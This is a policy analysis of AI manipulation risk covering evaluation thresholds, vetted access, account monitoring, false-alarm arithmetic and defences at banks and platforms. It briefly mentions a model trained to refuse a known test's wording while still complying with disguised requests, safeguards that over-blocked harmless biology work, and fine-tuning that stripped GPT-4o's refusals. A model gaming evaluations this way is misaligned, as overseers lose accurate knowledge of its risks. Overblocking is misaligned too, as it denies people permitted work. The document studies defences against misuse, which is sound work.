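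Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks it identified, how it analysed them and what it did about them, as the law firm BCLP explains. The process continues until the company judges every risk acceptable. Companies don't have to publish these reports in full, so the regulator may learn much more than outside researchers.

Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines work less well for manipulation because, while a power cut has an obvious start, a company may discover an influence operation only after months of investigation and may never find out whether it changed anyone's mind.

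### Other ways to set a threshold

Since a simple measure of persuasion no longer separates models, developers and regulators could measure something else. These are five possibilities.

| Threshold | What testers would measure | Have leading models passed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than human experts | Change in opinions or donations, compared with professional persuaders | Yes, in text conversations |
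| Real behaviour change | Share of people who take a costly action because of the AI | For small sums; unknown for large ones |
| Cost per person influenced | All spending, including reaching people, divided by the extra people influenced | Depends on who is using the model |
| Attempt rate under plain prompting | Share of clearly harmful requests that a model tries to carry out | Depends on the developer |
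| Running a whole campaign | Stages an agent completes without human help | Parts of one, in simulations |

Comparing AI with human experts is easy to explain, but the result depends on the rules of the contest. For example, AI's lead over coached elite debaters disappeared when researchers limited the speed and length of its responses. A company could therefore choose rules that keep its model below the threshold. Beating a champion debater on tax is also weak evidence of whether a model can defraud someone.

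Real behaviour is closer to the harm that matters, but testing it is expensive. In Google's policy studies, 12% of people who read cards donated money, compared with 15% of those who talked to Gemini. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 2,000 people in each group, which is nearly seven times as many people in total as the Gemini 3 Pro assessment had. Ethical limits also keep the sums low, and people may behave differently when they stand to lose much more. A model that is good at honest fundraising could also cross a threshold based on donations, unless testers check how it persuades people.

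Cost per person influenced would include delivery, which the other experiments mostly leave out, but it depends heavily on the user. For example, a hypothetical campaign might spend $59 on advertising and $1 on AI for each person it wins over. The owner of a popular app who could reach the same people for free would spend only $1 using the same model. A threshold would therefore have to specify the user and the audience, and testers would have to update it whenever advertising prices changed. They would also have to calculate a separate cost for each kind of harm, or a lost vote would count the same as a lost pension.

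Current models differ in how often they attempt manipulation when prompted plainly, and an unskilled user would notice immediately whether a model makes the attempt. This attempt rate costs little to measure because an AI can play the target, but it is sensitive to the details of the test. Gemini 3 Pro's rate, for example, fell when researchers shortened the prompt, and fell much further when they set the model to reason for longer. A developer could also train a model to refuse the wording of a well-known test while it still complies with requests that use a simple cover story.

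Attempt rate also measures safeguards, so it can't show how much damage a model could do if somebody removed them. It would work better as a minimum standard for every model than as a trigger for extra precautions. The standard would have to limit its harmful requests to clear cases, such as recruiting for a terrorist group, and also test a matching set of legitimate requests. Otherwise a company could meet it with a model that refuses to help charities and novelists.

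The most useful threshold for early warning may be whether an agent can run a whole campaign. Testers would give it a goal and a budget, and see whether it can choose targets, set up accounts, hold conversations, learn from failures and collect the money. Google's cyber tests show why the whole sequence matters. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested one part of an attack, but none of 13 that required an attack from start to finish. Testers who measured only separate skills would have thought the model was almost at the limit, but the longer test left room to measure improvement.

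Such a test would need simulated people and platforms, which may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. It could also set the threshold too high. An agent that can do everything except open a payment account would fail, even though a criminal who already has an account could supply the missing step in a few minutes. Testers should record each time a person had to step in, how long the help took and what the person needed to know. A model that needs an expert for an hour is much less dangerous than one that needs a beginner for two minutes, even though neither can finish the campaign alone.

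## Access controls and monitoring when many people can misuse a model

A developer can still release a model it finds dangerous if it can keep the dangerous abilities from most users. Companies do this for cyberattacks and biology by checking who people are before giving them full access. To do the same for manipulation, they would have to check a large share of all chatbot users, so they rely more on monitoring how people use their accounts. Much of the remaining protection has to come from banks, phone companies and social media platforms.

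### Checking users before they get full access

In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people who pass a check can use it.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many requests flagged by Fable's safeguards go to a less capable model, which in most applications is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. This has little effect on other users' results. On one scientific research test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards.

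Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the split. The abilities that help a security team find and fix a flaw also help a criminal exploit it, so the generally available models block most cyber work and defenders apply for an exemption. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, which require more proof as the work becomes more dangerous:

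- **Defense Access** covers tasks such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply with a passport or other photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** lets organisations attack systems they have permission to test. Up to 75 people in each can use it, and applicants need evidence such as professional certifications or a public record of flaws they have found.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

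Every tier prohibits extortion and election interference, and members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) similarly argues that access to cyber capabilities should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and log in with a physical security key. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. These institutions get more detailed answers, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

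Even in these fields, developers find it hard to block the right requests. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and admits that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in virology and toxicology. Most of the original biology blocks were evidently unnecessary.

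Some evidence suggests that the safeguards deter attackers. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was an attempt to copy the model's abilities. The rest involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June. The scammers and propagandists may also not have needed a stronger model.

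### Why the same check fits manipulation poorly

Redirecting manipulative requests to an older model would protect few people, because older models are already persuasive enough for many harmful purposes, including promoting conspiracy theories. Redirection helps with cyber requests because older models are worse at writing attack code. To redirect manipulative requests, a developer would also first have to distinguish them from requests for ordinary letters, sales pitches and homework.

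Security professionals can prove that they have a reason to apply for vetted access, but people who want to be persuasive have no equivalent proof. They include shopkeepers, charities, teenagers preparing for a debate and tenants who want a landlord to fix the heating. If a chatbot with 500 million users required vetting for persuasive writing and one user in twenty applied, the company would have 25 million applications to check, nearly all from harmless people.

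An identity check wouldn't reveal applicants' intentions either. The French advertising agency that Anthropic linked to about 70 fake news sites was a real business, so it might well have passed.

Rejected applicants could also switch to a small open-weight model, which is persuasive enough for many purposes without any further training.

### What companies can still restrict

Restrictions make more sense for the tools that turn one persuasive conversation into thousands, because far fewer people have an honest need for them.

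Bulk messaging is a good candidate for controls. An email or text-message provider can check a business's identity and limit new customers to 100 messages a day until it sees how recipients react. At that rate, a fraudster would need more than three months to contact 10,000 people, which gives some of them time to complain.

A voice-cloning service can require the speaker to read out a sentence that the service has just generated. A scammer who only has a recording from social media would fail this check. Voice-cloning software that people can run on their own computers has no such check, so the requirement would mainly stop beginners who rely on a commercial service.

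Fine-tuning should be restricted mainly because it can remove a model's refusals, as it did when FAR.AI retrained GPT-4o. GPT-4o's parameters aren't public, so anyone who wants to retrain it has to go through OpenAI. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and test the finished model before the customer gets it.

Anthropic's cyber program is a possible template for controlling automated accounts. Users approved to do security work on their own systems need separate approval for each service or product they offer customers, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. Similarly, a developer could let anyone use a model to write a persuasive message but require approval for an agent that contacts strangers by itself. People could still paste messages by hand, as workers in scam compounds do, but they would manage far fewer conversations.

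### Looking at messages, accounts and networks

Monitoring can examine individual exchanges, look for patterns in what one user does over days or weeks, and look for links between accounts that appear unrelated.

A single request for an affectionate message asking a grandmother for £800 after losing a wallet could come from a real grandson. If the same account requests that message for 40 different grandmothers, fraud is the obvious explanation. If ten accounts use that story, share a payment card and have phone numbers that people have reported to WhatsApp, an investigator has probably found an organised group.

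In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives a similar example from cybersecurity. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be innocent, but together they may reveal preparations for an attack.

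### Why most alarms are false

Looking at messages one at a time also fails because abuse is rare. As an invented example, suppose that ten million accounts hold 100 conversations each, a billion in total. A thousand of the accounts are abusive, and each has ten manipulative conversations, or 10,000 in all. The table compares a detector that judges single conversations with one that combines several signals about each account.

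| | Conversations | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Abusive | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of abusive ones caught | 90% | 90% |
| Share of innocent ones flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Abusive ones flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
| Innocent ones flagged | about 10,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.09% | 47% |

The conversation detector correctly clears 99% of innocent conversations, yet it raises about 1,100 false alarms for every real case. Spending two minutes on each alarm would take reviewers more than 330,000 hours. Reviewing the 1,900 flagged accounts for an hour each would take one person about a year.

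Abuse is ten times as common among accounts as among conversations in this example, but most of the improvement comes from the lower false-alarm rate. If the account detector wrongly flagged 1% of innocent accounts, only 0.9% of its flags would be correct.

### How a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is possible

Counting each account's alarms would help a lot. With the conversation detector, an innocent account sets off an average of one alarm per 100 conversations, and an abusive account sets off about ten. If the company flags only accounts with at least seven alarms, and the errors are independent, it catches 99% of abusers and flags about 0.007% of innocent users. Both rates are better than those in the table.

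But the detector's errors won't be independent, because a crime novelist or a fraud-prevention trainer may set it off repeatedly. If one account in a thousand belongs to someone like this, counting detections alone would flag another 10,000 innocent accounts, and only about 8.5% of flagged accounts would be abusive.

The company needs other evidence to distinguish the novelist from the fraudster. It could check whether the user pastes in replies from many different people, whether several accounts share a payment method, and whether another company has reported the user. Combining unrelated signals can greatly reduce false alarms. If two unrelated signals each match 1% of innocent accounts, only 0.01% match both. In practice, signals often overlap. A small charity's staff may share a payment card and also write very similar appeals, so a real system would probably produce more false alarms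 than this calculation suggests.

Even when 47% of flags are correct, a company that automatically banned every flagged account would be wrong more than half the time. The flags are better used as leads for an investigator, or as grounds for temporarily limiting how many messages an account can produce.

Account monitoring also depends on abusers misusing the model repeatedly. If 10,000 different people each had one of the 10,000 manipulative conversations, the seven-alarm rule would catch about five of them. One-off misuse is more likely when manipulation takes little skill, because someone with no criminal experience can try a fraud just once.

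### The cost to privacy

A company can't compare conversations from different weeks unless somebody stores them, and it doesn't know in advance which users' conversations it will need. In the example, it would have to keep the conversations of 9,999,000 innocent people, including their medical worries, business plans and family arguments.

Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. The company expected the requirement to be unpopular with customers, according to Axios, and saw a real risk to its business if competitors did not follow.

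Both companies have since designed systems that expose less data. OpenAI's "Private Safety Processing" looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or replies. Anthropic's system can store the data in the customer's cloud account, and it sends warnings to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's reviewers. More than 100 customers helped develop it, including large banks whose rules restrict who may see certain information.

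These designs suit a bank that wants to know whether someone has stolen its login details. They would do little good if the customer were running the scam, because the warnings would go to the scammer. Deciding which customers are eligible is therefore also a safeguard. OpenAI designed its system for businesses, so it doesn't change how the company handles data from ordinary ChatGPT users. A lone fraudster is more likely to be an ordinary user than a business customer.

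A thirty-day retention period may also be too short to detect manipulation. A romance scam can last longer than that, and some influence operations run for months. Keeping data longer would reveal more of this activity, but it would also increase the amount of private data that thieves could steal or governments could demand.

### How developers find abusive accounts

Published cases show how much developers depend on outside information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers ran investment, romance and gambling schemes, and posed as police officers to demand payment of fines. They used ChatGPT to translate messages, invent personas and create images of forged documents.

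Some of the evidence involved no persuasion. Users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. A detector trained only on manipulative messages would have missed these signs of organised crime and possibly forced labour. Some of the people using the accounts may therefore have been victims themselves.

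OpenAI banned the accounts, shared its findings with industry partners and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. It estimated from the scammers' own messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses or calculate a total. OpenAI's earlier case study, *Scam operations* (2025), covers similar networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

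Social media can also reveal connections between accounts. In its June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations, OpenAI linked two groups of X accounts partly because members of both quoted the same post within a few hours. The accounts quoting it were all new and had few or no followers. One of the groups did not appear to have posted anything written by ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not have found it just by matching posts to its own records.

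Anthropic also combines automated detection with human investigation, which is how it identified the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse. It then used the results to update its classifiers and look for more of the behaviour high-risk users shared.

Companies need to share information because no company sees a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors rarely use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. An AI company may see the script, a messaging service the recipients and a bank the payments. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since someone whom one company wrongly reports could lose accounts with several others.

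These cases are good evidence that monitoring can stop organised groups. They can't show what share of abuse it stops, because a company can't count the abusive accounts it fails to notice.

### Protection outside the AI company

Platforms, banks and phone companies can act regardless of which model, if any, wrote a message. That makes them especially important against misuse of open-weight models, which no developer can monitor.

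Social media platforms can limit how far a message spreads, but they have to act quickly. They removed many of the accounts in the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi within days, but the fake video about James Talarico had already spread widely when X suspended the account that posted it. No one can tell how many people would have seen the material in either case if the platforms had done nothing.

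Banks can intervene at the stage where AI helps fraudsters least. They can check that the name on an account matches the intended recipient, delay a large first payment, call the customer, or block the payment, as the retired physician's bank did. Banks raise false alarms too, but a customer whose payment arrives a few hours late usually suffers less than one who loses an account.

Rules can also give banks a stronger financial reason to find and close fraudsters' accounts. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The firm that sent the payment and the firm that holds the fraudster's account share the cost.

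Phone companies can limit automated calls from new customers and block calls that falsely display a bank's number. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent to use them. Criminals will ignore this requirement, but the ruling gives regulators a clearer basis for acting against companies that carry or place such calls.

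Disclosure rules have better experimental evidence, but it doesn't favor simple labels. In the experiment on chatbot transparency, only a warning that the AI intended to persuade people reduced the AI's effect on them. Requiring disclosure of intent could therefore help against political campaigns and companies that obey the law. For fraud, the warning has to come from somebody else, such as a messaging app when a stranger first writes or a bank when a customer tries to pay. The experiment doesn't show whether a warning would stop someone from sending money to a person they believe they love.

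Chatbots can also help the targets of scams. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. This figure is based on the company's internal signals and measures uses rather than losses prevented. One scammer may use a chatbot to deceive many people, and many targets never become suspicious enough to ask a chatbot for help.

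### Which measures to put first

The best ranking of these measures depends on how much expertise a harm requires. In the table, "low floor" refers to harms an amateur can already commit, such as a small fraud, and "high floor" to harms that take rare expertise a strong model might provide, such as a biological attack. Nobody has tested these measures against one another, so the ranking is a judgement.

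| Priority | Low floor | High floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls on payments and delivery | Vetted access to the strongest models |
| 2 | Account and network monitoring | Refusals and filters for dangerous subjects |
| 3 | Restrictions on bulk messaging and similar tools | Controls on materials and equipment |
| 4 | Warnings and help for targets | Account and network monitoring |
| 5 | Refusals of clearly harmful requests | Restrictions on bulk messaging and similar tools |
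| 6 | Vetted access to the strongest models | Warnings and help for targets |

When manipulation takes little skill, payment and delivery controls come first because they work regardless of which model is used and affect steps that a chatbot can't complete for the user. Monitoring comes next because professional fraudsters repeat themselves, though it will often miss one-off offenders. Restrictions on bulk tools limit how many people each manipulator can reach. Warnings have modest effects, but they also protect people from undetected manipulators. Refusals are still worthwhile for requests such as help recruiting terrorists, but an ordinary scammer can switch to a more compliant model. Vetted access comes last because weaker models are sufficient for manipulation.

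Vetting is much more practical when misuse requires a lot of skill. Few people need help with dangerous virology, most of them work for institutions that a company can check, and an attacker who is refused access and turns to a weaker model may still lack a crucial step. Filters keep that knowledge from everyone else. Monitoring is a lower priority because a bank might tolerate a detector that misses 10% of small frauds, but no government could accept one that misses 10% of attempts to start a pandemic.

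Large frauds take more skill than small ones, but the order of priority for controls on low-skill misuse still suits them, because much of the remaining difficulty lies in moving the money. Vetting who can use a model wouldn't affect that step, but banks can make it harder.

The most serious objection to shifting effort from access controls to monitoring is that a developer can only monitor its own service. If a small open-weight model is good enough for manipulation, determined manipulators can switch to it, and the company will be storing millions of innocent people's conversations to catch the careless manipulators who stay. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises open-weight models that operators run locally.

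Many operators still use hosted models, even though they could avoid monitoring by running their own. The Chinese groups in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT even to criticise American AI, for reasons OpenAI could not determine, and every recent scam-compound worker whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed also used ChatGPT. Vetted access has the same weakness as monitoring, since it doesn't affect someone who runs another model at home. For manipulation, the ability to switch models is therefore a better argument for spending more on defences at banks and platforms than for requiring identity checks for ordinary conversation.

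The objection is stronger in biology. Vetting can stop an attacker from getting help, while monitoring usually works only after some misuse has occurred. If a company finds a scam network late, it can still protect the next victims, but finding a biological attacker late may not help at all. A developer should therefore not weaken its checks on who can use a model for virology in order to expand its fraud monitoring.
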